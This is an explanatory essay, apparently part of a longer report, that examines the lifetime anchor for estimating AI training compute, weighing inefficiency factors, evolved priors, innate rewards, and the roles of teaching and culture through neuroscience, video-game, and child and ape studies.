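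Byrnes's answer about data follows directly from his assumptions. A machine that learned in the same way as a brain would need about as much experience as a brain, so GPT-3's 100 lifetimes of data would not be evidence about such a machine. They are still good evidence about GPT-3 and its successors, which learn in a different way. Cotra was asking about the methods of 2020, and her evidence still applies to those.

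When Byrnes argues about the factor, he doesn't discuss how larger models both use more compute per data point and need more data. But he says elsewhere in the post that a brain-like algorithm need not follow the scaling laws of neural networks, which relate size, data and performance. If it doesn't, a larger model might not need more data.

Byrnes's 2023 post shows how far brains depart from the pattern by comparing the computation used in training and in work. Raising a person to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of that engineer's work. For AI models, Karnofsky put the equivalent ratio at several hundred million. Some people explain the difference by saying that a learner as large as the brain would ideally train for millions of years, but humans die too soon. On that view, the short human training period is not evidence of a better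 algorithm. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference.

In 2021 he did not respond to Cotra's point about evolved priors, saying that replying to all of her reasons would take him too far into neuroscience. In 2023 he suggested that a small team of programmers could reproduce the brain's innate design with some trial and error. That is close to what Cotra had in mind, since the trials would take computation.

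Byrnes and Cotra are therefore mostly estimating different things. Cotra's factor is for the learning methods available in 2020, and Byrnes's is for an algorithm that nobody had discovered. Both could be right, in which case the factor would fall from 1,000 or more to below 1 when researchers found the algorithm. Byrnes thinks the most likely way for his 2023 estimate to be badly wrong is that researchers miss some important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with brute force, which is roughly the situation Cotra describes.

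### What different factors imply

The table applies four possible factors to the raw figure of 10^24 FLOP. The costs cover only computation, both at Cotra's 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar and at the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour for an H100 that averages 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Inefficiency factor | What it would mean | Training requirement | Cost in 2020 | Cost in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
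| 0.1 | Direct code beats the brain tenfold | 10^23 FLOP | $1 million | $76,000 |
| 1 | Machines match the brain | 10^24 FLOP | $10 million | $760,000 |
| 1,000 | Cotra's median | 10^27 FLOP | $10 billion | $760 million |
| 100,000 | Top of the manufacturing range | 10^29 FLOP | $1 trillion | $76 billion |

These factors span six orders of magnitude, compared with four for Carlsmith's range of brain speeds. The figure in each row could still be 100 times higher or lower if the brain's speed is at one end of that range.

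If the factor is 0.1, the AlphaStar run of 2019 used enough computation to train a transformative model, and the absence of transformative AI in 2020 is hard to explain unless the right algorithm was missing, as Byrnes assumes. If the factor is 1,000, training a transformative model would have cost about 10,000 times as much as AlphaStar. No developer had trained a model on anything like that scale by 2020, so the absence of transformative AI is unsurprising with a factor of 1,000 or 100,000.

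## Accounting for what evolution supplies before birth

The count of 10^24 FLOP starts with a newborn's brain, which evolution produced through a much longer search. If an adult's abilities come mostly from that search, the lifetime figure greatly understates the compute needed to produce them from scratch.

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, describes animal intelligence as the product of two nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution changes the genome across generations, and in the inner loop, a single animal learns during its life. Zador argues that training a neural network from random starting parameters has to accomplish what both loops do, so he thinks "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning".

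The objection is easier to weigh as a sum:

total cost = cost of obtaining a newborn's starting point + cost of learning from there

The lifetime anchor estimates the compute needed for learning and assumes that producing the starting point takes almost none. The size of this error depends on what a newborn's brain contains and how engineers could produce an equivalent.

### What a newborn's brain might contain

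Evolved priors are the structure, biases and drives that the genome gives a brain before it has learned anything. They could include:

- Stored knowledge, such as what a face looks like or how objects move.
- An architecture, meaning the types of neuron and the pattern of connections between brain regions.
- A learning rule, the procedure by which experience changes the synapses.
- Innate rewards, which make some experiences feel good, bad or interesting. Their counterpart in machine learning is the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

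Engineers choose a neural network's architecture, learning rule and loss function. They usually start its parameters at random and supply no stored knowledge.

A network's architecture can build in useful assumptions without storing any facts. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. Zador points out that this design came partly from studies of the visual cortex, so in this case researchers copied an evolved prior without repeating the evolution that produced it.

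Many animals inherit much more than an architecture. A colt can walk within hours, and a spider can hunt from birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. He also calls humans an outlier, because they stay immature longer than perhaps any other animal. How mice burrow is therefore weak evidence about how people come to do science or write software.

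### Removing familiar cues from a video game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people depend on what they already know. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They gave players no instructions. They then redrew the game in several versions that hid familiar cues but kept the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

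| Cue removed | How the game changed | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original game | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Meaning of objects | Plain coloured blocks replaced the objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Meaning, reversed | Dangers looked like coins and ice cream, and the key and door looked dangerous | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Which things are objects | Coloured blocks, mostly decoys, covered the platforms | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
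| What can be walked on or climbed | Empty space had textures like those of ladders and platforms | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Similar things behave alike | Empty space had textures, and every platform and ladder looked different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| How to use a ladder | Climbing required alternating left and right key presses | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| All the visual cues about objects | The game hid meaning, objects, uses and similarity together | Over 20 minutes | 40 |

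Rotating the screen so that things fell sideways raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

The cues helped people guess what to do next. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 players did so when both were plain blocks. With all the visual cues hidden, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing. Because of these dropouts, the average may understate the difficulty.

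To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, the researchers tested a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the agent. Hiding the objects, their meanings or their uses made no significant difference to the agent, which had no prior knowledge of these things. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the assumption about visual similarity built into its convolutional network.

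People who played the smaller game needed about 3,000 actions with ordinary graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. The agent needed about 4 million in either case. Unfamiliar graphics therefore reduced the human advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. Some of the remaining advantage must have come from other knowledge, since the players still understood gravity and arrow keys, but people may also have a better way of learning.

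The experiment's main limitation for the lifetime anchor is that the players were adults. People learn after birth that a key opens a door, and the 10^24 FLOP already includes those years of learning. The experiment therefore shows that prior knowledge is valuable, but not that evolution supplied it.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people assumed that a princess was the goal, went straight to her, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

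### Giving a program human-like assumptions

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) did the reverse in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, building human-like assumptions into a program called EMPA. The program assumes that a game consists of objects that affect one another when they touch, and that some objects have goals. Its guesses about a new game are short programs that describe the kinds of object, what happens when they collide, and how a player wins or loses. EMPA favours the guesses that best explain what it has seen. It then plans a route to an object it hasn't touched yet, to find out what happens, and uses what it learns to plan how to win.

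The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. Every object was a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. They measured learning by combining how much of a game a player finished with how quickly:

learning efficiency = (levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ actions taken)

EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 actions, while Double DQN took 250,000 to win the first two. A version of EMPA that explored at random instead of planning its exploration failed badly on games where the player had to do several things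 in order.

So the right assumptions can reduce the experience a learner needs by a factor of a thousand or more, at least in simple games. But the test suited EMPA unusually well. The program received a list of objects and their positions, whereas a person has to find them on a screen, and it described its guesses in a subset of the language the games were written in. Tsividis and colleagues also counted actions, not FLOP. EMPA simulates many possible futures before it moves, so it may save much less computation than experience.

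Readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about what the result means. One argued that much of people's efficiency must come from their priors, because known learning methods can match people once given similar priors. Another replied that EMPA isn't a deep learning system and so provides no evidence about deep learning. EMPA shows that good priors can be enough to match people at these games, but people might reach the same efficiency in some other way. Tsividis and colleagues attribute human assumptions to "evolution, development and culture" and leave open how much each contributes.

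### What infants expect

Studies of newborns are better evidence about what comes before learning. Zador cites findings that human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys with no experience of faces prefer them the first time they see any. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists recognizing face-like shapes among the abilities that seem to develop without training, and notes that humans can do it in the womb. Each person still has to learn whose face is whose, and Zador describes the innate circuits as scaffolding for that learning.

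Expectations about objects also appear early. Dubey and colleagues summarise research in which infants as young as two months expected an object to move as a connected whole. At three to five months, infants begin to group things by similarity. They can't quickly recognise particular kinds of object until 18 to 24 months, or tell a walkable step from a cliff until about 18 months. This order roughly matches the importance of the cues in the video game, where hiding which things were objects hurt performance the most.

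Two-month-olds have already had time to learn. At Cotra's rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in two months, or 0.5% of the raw lifetime figure. Infants therefore either inherit a basic notion of objects or learn it with very little computation. If they learn it, programmers wouldn't need to build it into a machine with an equally good learning algorithm.

A few innate abilities may also lead to a lot of learning. In the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, who works on neuroscience and AI, describes a 2012 computer model of infant learning by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman. The model starts with a simple detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The mover is usually a hand, so the model learns to recognise hands. It also has an innate face detector, which draws its attention to the eyes. Because people tend to look at what their hands are doing, it can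 then learn to work out where they are looking. The model shows only that children could learn this way.

### How much the genome can hold

The human genome is too small to contain a trained brain. It has about three billion base pairs, each of which can take one of four values and so carries two bits. Cotra gives the total as 750 megabytes. A brain has at least 10^14 synapses, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, more than 130,000 times as much.

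The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* against the idea that evolution was a kind of pre-training for humans. Patel says the largest AI models have roughly five trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model would take up about 6,700 times as much space as the genome. Patel gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, which allows a byte for each base pair. The correct figure is smaller, which makes the argument stronger.

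Zador makes a similar calculation for the brain's wiring. Specifying which of 10^11 neurons a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits, so a list of 10^14 connections would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the human genome. The genome therefore has to contain rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to each other. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its genome could specify every connection.

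Rules can still carry knowledge. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this with a pair of neural networks, a large one to do a task and a small one to act as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small network produces the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a while, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, and used the result as the large network's new starting point. They repeated this many times. The goal was to minimise

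J = E + γH

where E is the large network's error before any further training, H is the size of the small network, and γ sets how much size counts against accuracy.

One pair learned to read handwritten digits. The large network had about 600,000 parameters and the small one about 2,000, a 322-fold compression. The large network identified 94% of digits correctly as soon as the small one generated it, compared with 10% for a random network and 98% after full training. With 1,038-fold compression, it still identified 79% correctly. On a harder task with colour photographs, 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% for a fully trained network.

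A genome much smaller than a brain can therefore encode a skill. But these compression ratios are hundreds of times smaller than the 600,000 that Zador's calculation requires, and recognising digits takes far less knowledge than most adult work. The experiment makes inherited skills like face detection more believable, but it isn't evidence that a genome could contain anything like an adult's education.

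The inherited connections also gave the network a head start but did not make it learn faster. On the photographs, it improved at the same rate as a network that had started with random connections and reached the same accuracy through training. An inheritance like this would let a brain skip the early stages of learning but would not reduce the training required for the later ones.

Results on new tasks varied. A network with inherited connections for digits learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than a random one. Connections from the photograph task helped with reading house numbers when the network inherited only the early layers, which detect general features of images, but did harm when it inherited the last layers. In *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, Middlebrooks (2024) reports Zador's interpretation that compression throws away "the junk" and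 keeps what matters. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) similarly describes the bottleneck as helping generalisation. In a follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), generated connections kept a simpler structure than directly learned ones on both tasks tested.

The capacity argument limits how much information evolution passed on, but not how much computation evolution needed to find that information. A 16-byte encryption key fits in a single line of text, but it has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and someone without clues might have to try a large share of them. Similarly, the genome could contain a short and simple learning algorithm that took an enormous amount of computation to find. In Shuvaev and colleagues' experiment, producing even the 2,000-parameter "genome" required training the large network repeatedly.

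### Innate rewards and learning from scratch

Marblestone thinks the most important thing in the genome may be its loss functions. In his essay, he divides machine learning into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He argues that engineers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training signals.

He draws on Byrnes, who divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It produces little of use at birth and, much like a neural network with random parameters, acquires its abilities from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed. It controls reflexes and sends the signals that reward or discourage what the learning subsystem does.

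Survival and reproduction alone would be poor training signals, because an animal would die before learning much from them. The steering subsystem therefore rewards many smaller things, such as food, warmth, play and exploration. Play and exploration help a young animal practise skills it will need later. People pay attention to faces and voices, while a beaver may find picking up sticks rewarding. On this view, squirrels and humans use similar learning machinery but learn very different things because their rewards differ.

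Some biological evidence supports this division. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there and left the cortex fairly uniform. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different signals to different parts of a learning centre. Marblestone acknowledges that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from proven.

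Byrnes and Zador disagree less than they seem to. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, but many of his examples, such as burrowing and avoiding predators, could belong to a fixed steering subsystem. He also notes that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have similar wiring, which fits Byrnes's picture of a general learner. They disagree more about how much of human ability depends on the fixed subsystem.

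Well-chosen rewards can help a machine learn. The agent in Dubey and colleagues' experiment had an extra reward for curiosity, and two other methods without one were still far from finishing the small game after 10 million steps. But Byrnes doubts that rewards explain much of the difference in efficiency between brains and current AI, according to the LessWrong post he commented on. He attributes most of the difference to an undiscovered kind of model-based reinforcement learning, in which the learner builds a model of the world and uses it to plan.

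The same post gives reasons to doubt that the brain has a better basic learning rule. Brains probably don't use backpropagation, the method that calculates how each parameter in a neural network should change. Researchers have proposed more biologically realistic rules, but these have not matched backpropagation on large AI systems. The brain's rule may be a response to the limits of living cells and offer no advantage on a chip.

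### Sutskever's argument from recent skills

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that evolution has probably given people a great deal of inherited knowledge for vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to their ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. This could explain why a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. But mathematics and coding didn't exist until recently, so natural selection can't have prepared people for them specifically. If people still learn them quickly and reliably, Sutskever argues, they probably "just have better machine learning, period", meaning a better general ability to learn.

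The argument is persuasive against the idea that people inherit knowledge of mathematics or programming, but less so against the idea that evolved priors help with new skills. A child who learns geometry may reuse an evolved sense of space, and a programmer may reuse abilities that evolved for language or planning. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the interview's comparisons between AI training and evolution as "seat-of-the-pants speculation". Sutskever also mentions, as a possible complication, that neurons may do more computation than people think.

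Even if Sutskever is right, evolution still produced the better learning algorithm. Engineers would not have to reproduce a large store of knowledge, but they would still have to find a general method of learning.

Byrnes makes a related point about driving. He accepts that it's unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with a self-driving company's data, because the teenager also has years of other experience. But he argues that no existing algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books. In this comparison, the machine has as much experience as the teenager but lacks what the teenager inherited through evolution. Its expected failure is evidence that something is missing, which could be a learning algorithm or a set of evolved priors.

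Zador doubts that language and reasoning were the hard part of evolution. Language may be only a few hundred thousand years old, and he sees it as a small addition to 500 million years of evolution of perception and movement. In 2019 he suggested that AI researchers should first aim for the intelligence of a mouse. Large language models have since learned to use language and reason without the abilities of a mouse, and Zador told Middlebrooks that he had been wrong to expect such models to fail without experience of the physical world. Their success suggests that a machine can reach some human abilities without most of what evolution supplied, although these models learn from text in which people have recorded what they know.

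### The cost of finding or copying the starting point

If training had to repeat evolution's search, the compute for one lifetime of learning would be negligible. Cotra estimates that the search took 10^41 FLOP, assuming that all the nervous systems alive at one time performed about 10^25 FLOP/s, over roughly 10^16 seconds. One lifetime of learning would add one part in 10^17 to that total.

There are good reasons to expect engineers to need less computation than evolution did. Cotra points out that the number of animals alive depends on how many the environment can support, and nothing limited that number to save computation. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, since a clever animal can die by accident, while an engineer can test for the ability directly. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took less computation than animal nervous systems performed in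 one second of evolution. If AI training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

But even a search a million times more efficient than evolution would take 10^35 FLOP, which is 100 billion times the raw lifetime estimate.

Engineers could avoid most of the search by copying or designing the priors. EMPA's designers wrote its assumptions about objects and goals by hand, with no evolutionary search. Curiosity rewards are simple enough to program. The LessWrong post suggests that other human drives may be more intricate and take considerable computation to rediscover. Marblestone thinks testing and refining Byrnes's theory would take some very large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years. Those projects wouldn't add much to the training compute, though they would require money and time.

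The table shows how these possibilities change the total. It assumes that each trial is as efficient as a brain and leaves out Cotra's inefficiency factor.

| How engineers obtain the starting point | Cost of the starting point | Total with one lifetime of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Copy it from biology or write it by hand | Negligible | 10^24 FLOP |
| 1,000 trials, each 1% of a lifetime | 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
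| 1,000 trials, each a full lifetime | 10^27 FLOP | About 10^27 FLOP |
| Search a million times more efficiently than evolution | 10^35 FLOP | About 10^35 FLOP |
| Repeat evolution's search | 10^41 FLOP | About 10^41 FLOP |

A thousand full-length trials would take as much compute as Cotra's median estimate of 10^27 FLOP. Her inefficiency factor of 1,000 already partly accounts for the work of building in a baby's priors, so adding all of the trials' compute to her estimate would count some of it twice.

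Engineers might also train a machine without human-like priors and let it learn everything from data. This would avoid the search, but the learning would take more compute. In the video games, agents without human assumptions often needed hundreds or thousands of times as much experience as people, similar to the gap Cotra cites for her inefficiency factor. The games are only a rough guide, because they were simple and the human players had years of learning as well as evolved priors.

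Developers would have to find a good starting point only once. The first transformative model might need 10^27 FLOP of trials before its own training began, but later models could reuse its design and would need only the computation for learning.

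## Accounting for teaching and inherited culture

Children learn counting, writing, algebra and chemistry from adults and books, which pass on what other people worked out over thousands of years. The raw lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP includes only the computation done by the learner's brain, and leaves out the brains of the child's teachers and of everyone who discovered what the child learned. Cotra gives four reasons for raising the figure, but doesn't mention teaching or culture in any of them.

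Teaching adds little to the total computation. Discovering what is taught may have taken vastly more computation than learning it does, but people have already made those discoveries, and both a child and an AI model can use the results.

### The computation of teachers

Suppose that a child attends school for 13 years, 1,000 hours a year, with a private teacher whose brain runs at Cotra's rate:

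13 years × 1,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 5% of the raw lifetime figure. In a class of 25, each child's share is about 0.2%.

This estimate is too high because much of a teacher's brain activity goes to seeing, standing up and unrelated thoughts, but it is also too low because it leaves out teaching by parents and other children. Even if one adult gave a child undivided attention for 16 hours a day until age 18, the adult's brain would perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, raising the total by less than half.

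Teachers also had to learn their subjects. A teacher who takes classes of 25 for 30 years provides the equivalent of about 58 complete schoolings. Dividing the 10^24 FLOP of the teacher's own upbringing among these schoolings adds about 2% to each student's compute.

These corrections are all tiny compared with the uncertainty about the brain's computing speed. The importance of teaching may still far exceed its share of the computation, since a single sentence from a teacher can save a child years of trial and error.

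### The computation of everyone who made the discoveries

About 10^11 people have ever lived. If each of their brains performed 10^24 FLOP, the total is 10^35 FLOP, which is 100 billion times the raw lifetime figure but a millionth of Cotra's estimate for evolution.

10^35 FLOP is almost certainly much too high an estimate of the computation that produced human culture. Many of the people it counts died in childhood, and those who grew up used their brains mostly for everyday life. People in different places also made the same discoveries independently, and some knowledge was lost. If one part in 10,000 of all this brain activity went into discoveries that survived, those discoveries took 10^31 FLOP, but nobody knows the right fraction. No adult learns more than a small part of what humanity knows, so the discoveries that one adult relies on took less computation than the whole.

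The figure isn't a strict ceiling either. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, the total is 10^37. Discovery also required more than computation. A farmer who wants to know which seeds survive a drought has to wait for a drought, however fast the farmer thinks.

Dividing the total of 10^35 FLOP equally among everyone who ever lived gives 10^24 FLOP each, so a person's average share of the compute that produced human culture is at most one more lifetime. Anyone who had to repeat all that discovery alone would need far more compute than people who could share it.

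Whether a machine would have to repeat it depends on how much of human ability comes from other people and how much of that a machine can inherit.

### Comparing toddlers with apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether humans start out generally cleverer than other apes or mainly better at learning from one another. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some were physical tasks, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, comparing quantities, or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze, or understanding a gesture that showed where a reward was.

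| Kind of task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | About 68% correct | About 68% | About 59% |
| Social | About 74% correct | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The children were clearly ahead only on the social tasks. If humans simply had more general intelligence, they should have been ahead on both kinds. Chimpanzees did better at adding quantities together and at using the stick, though the children did better when they had to judge cause and effect before acting.

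Herrmann and colleagues conclude that children have an early, specialised ability to absorb what their group knows, and that this ability produces most other human skills. They predict that a child raised outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. If that is right, a human brain that performed 10^24 FLOP in isolation would end up with abilities much closer to an ape's than to an engineer's.

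The experiment supports this prediction only indirectly. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the children had matched much older animals. Human brains also keep maturing after age two and a half, so some later abilities may come from growth rather than teaching. The children had been using language for about a year, so they had already absorbed some culture, and unlike the apes, they were tested by a member of their own species.

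The tasks may also be too simple to reveal differences in general intelligence. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar performance in ravens and great apes, although a raven's brain is far smaller than an ape's. Toddlers and chimpanzees who get the same score on tests like these may still perform very differently on harder ones.

MacLean (2016) distinguishes how cumulative culture affects human thinking from how humans became so cultural. Herrmann and colleagues' results are mostly relevant to the second question. The social skills they measured are largely part of the starting point that evolution supplied, and a machine would need some equivalent of them to learn from a teacher.

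### Building on what others have found

Cumulative culture is knowledge that improves as each generation adds to what it learned from the last. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues looked for a small version of it by giving a three-stage puzzle box to children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. Sliding a door gave a poor reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further and gave a better one, and then turning a dial gave the best. The chimpanzees and capuchins received carrot, then apple, then grapes, while the children received increasingly large and attractive stickers.

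The researchers gave the box to groups of animals and to eight groups of children, 35 in all, aged three and four. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four more had reached the second. Chimpanzees in other groups, which included a trained female who could open all three stages, did little better. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours. Fifteen of the children reached the third stage, though they had only two and a half hours.

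The children talked to each other about the box ("push that button there") and copied each other. The researchers counted 23 cases of direct teaching and 215 gifts of stickers among the children, and saw neither behavior among the animals.

| Stage reached | Children | Received teaching | Mostly copied others | Received gifts | Had none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
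| First | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 15 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Dean and colleagues argue that social support caused the success. They say a clever child might copy more, but that wouldn't explain why other children taught that child or handed over stickers. One child's early success could also have produced that support, by giving the rest of the group more to copy, someone who could teach them, and more stickers to share. All of the children worked in groups, so we don't know from this study how many would have reached the third stage alone.

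Later research has made the difference between humans and chimpanzees look smaller. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) found that chimpanzees could learn a skill from others after failing to invent it themselves (*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*). Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees for decades, argues that local techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey look like additions to older, more widespread ones, as described in *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees*. He is inferring this history, since nobody watched the techniques develop.

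Chimpanzees seem less willing than young children to give up a method that works. In the experiments described in *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees learned a laborious way to open a box and then saw a quicker one. Few switched until the researchers made the old method much less efficient. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test with 167 American children aged three to five, most of whom switched.

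These studies tested children from few kinds of upbringing. Dean and colleagues recruited theirs from three nurseries in Scotland, and *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* points out that research on tool use rarely includes children outside industrialised Western societies.

### Growing up without a shared language

Nobody can ethically raise a child without culture as an experiment, but some deaf children grow up without a language they can perceive. When their hearing families know no sign language, these children often invent their own gestures, called homesign.

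Deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another until special schools opened in Managua in the late 1970s. The first pupils combined the signs they had each used at home into a shared system, and younger pupils turned it into a full language. In 2004 Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek compared how 30 signers, ten from each of three successive waves of pupils, described cartoon events such as a cat rolling down a hill. Hearing Nicaraguans who gestured while they spoke showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, and the oldest signers usually did the same. The younger signers mostly made a sign for each, one after the other, and separate signs can be recombined in new sentences.

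Children can therefore add structure to a language that their elders never taught them. If 400 children took ten years to do this, their brains performed about 10^26 FLOP, which is about a hundred lifetimes' worth of computation but far less than 10^35 FLOP. However, they did this as a community, in a society that already had tools, money and schools.

Number seems harder to reinvent. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied four Nicaraguan adults who had only homesign. They had jobs and handled money, but when they communicated about more than three objects, they didn't consistently hold up the right number of fingers. They also made mistakes when matching a set of more than three objects with another set of the same size. Hearing adults who had never been to school did much better, so a lack of schooling doesn't fully explain the errors. Four people is a very small sample, but the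 result suggests that a healthy adult brain, after 10^24 FLOP or so in a society full of numbers, may still lack exact counting if nobody has passed on the words for it.

### Henrich's case for culture, and doubts about it

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, has made the best-known case that human success depends more on culture than on individual intelligence. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition of 1860–61, whose leaders died in the Australian interior after living partly on nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared properly. Local Aboriginal people knew from their culture how to prepare it, but the explorers, who had normal human brains, couldn't work it out in an emergency.

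Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, extend the argument from knowledge to thinking. They argue that cultural evolution has spread cognitive work across communities, and that scientific, legal and political institutions let a group reach better conclusions than an unorganized crowd would. If they are right, one adult's brain is a poor unit for measuring what it takes to do science, because every scientist relies on other people's thinking.

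The stories of lost explorers show that local knowledge is valuable, but they are weaker evidence about raw ability. Chimpanzees have lived in the same forests for a very long time without developing anything like the recipe for nardoo, so people must be much better at producing knowledge as well as receiving it.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, an online forum post, doubts that anyone can confidently say that passing on knowledge was the main cause of human success. Another possible cause is fire, which let people spend much less energy on digestion. The post also distinguishes culture from a greater capacity to transmit what a brain has learned, though many accounts treat the two as the same.

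Genes and culture also influenced each other. According to *Limits to Learning*, another forum post, cooking allowed people to evolve weaker jaws and shorter guts, and the growing amount of knowledge to learn favoured a longer childhood. So the decades of learning included in the 10^24 FLOP may themselves result from culture. For the same reason, the compute attributed to evolution overlaps with the compute attributed to culture, and adding the two would count some of it twice.

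### What AI models inherit from text

A language model learns from much of what people have written, so, like a child who is taught, it doesn't have to discover arithmetic or chemistry for itself. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, describes human text as the compressed output of a very long process, which a model inherits through training.

The lifetime anchor estimates the compute needed to train a model today, when past discoveries are already available to developers. Both a child and a model can learn from those discoveries, so comparing them is reasonably fair. This is a good reply to the objection that the anchor leaves out the compute used to make the discoveries, which could be as much as 10^35 FLOP. The model also has one advantage over the child, because it can read about every subject and no child has time to do that.

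The reply works only to the extent that text carries what children get from other people. Developers can't access much of what people write, such as medical files and companies' internal documents, and many skills are never written down. Reading about how to ride a bicycle, for example, isn't enough to learn to ride one. *Persistent Homology as a Theory of Emergent Structure* (2025), a theoretical paper, distinguishes between cumulative knowledge and cumulative competence. Writing lets knowledge build up over generations, but each reader has to interpret a skilled person's description of their experience and rebuild the skill from it.

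Text also isn't tailored to the learner. The child who said "push that button there" was watching another child get stuck and gave the advice that would help at that moment. A textbook gives every reader the same explanation, whatever mistakes they make.

Live correction is valuable partly because it comes quickly. Cotra gives the example of small children, who mostly seek adults' approval in the moment. Adults approve of homework and toothbrushing, so immediate feedback teaches children habits whose benefits come years later. She suggests human feedback could do the same for AI. In her neural network hypotheses, the training compute required is proportional to how long feedback takes, so a good teacher could reduce it by several orders of magnitude.

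### Supplying what text leaves out

AI developers now pay for much of the teaching that ordinary text lacks. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes a multibillion-dollar-a-year industry that hires experts to write training material. Each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who produce worked examples, explain their reasoning and write rubrics for grading a model's answers. The jobs are very specific, such as turning old files into polished Word documents or writing realistic reviews of a company before a merger.

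The explanations put some tacit skill into words, and the rubrics let a computer correct a model thousands of times without a person watching. This kind of reinforcement learning works only on tasks that the model can already solve occasionally, so developers must match the difficulty of the tasks to the model's ability, as a tutor would with a student.

But this is a very laborious kind of teaching. A student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each one. Patel also points out that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. A model that has already read most of the written record still seems to need teaching on something like that scale. Its difficulty therefore can't come only from a lack of human culture, and the way it learns is probably also a cause.

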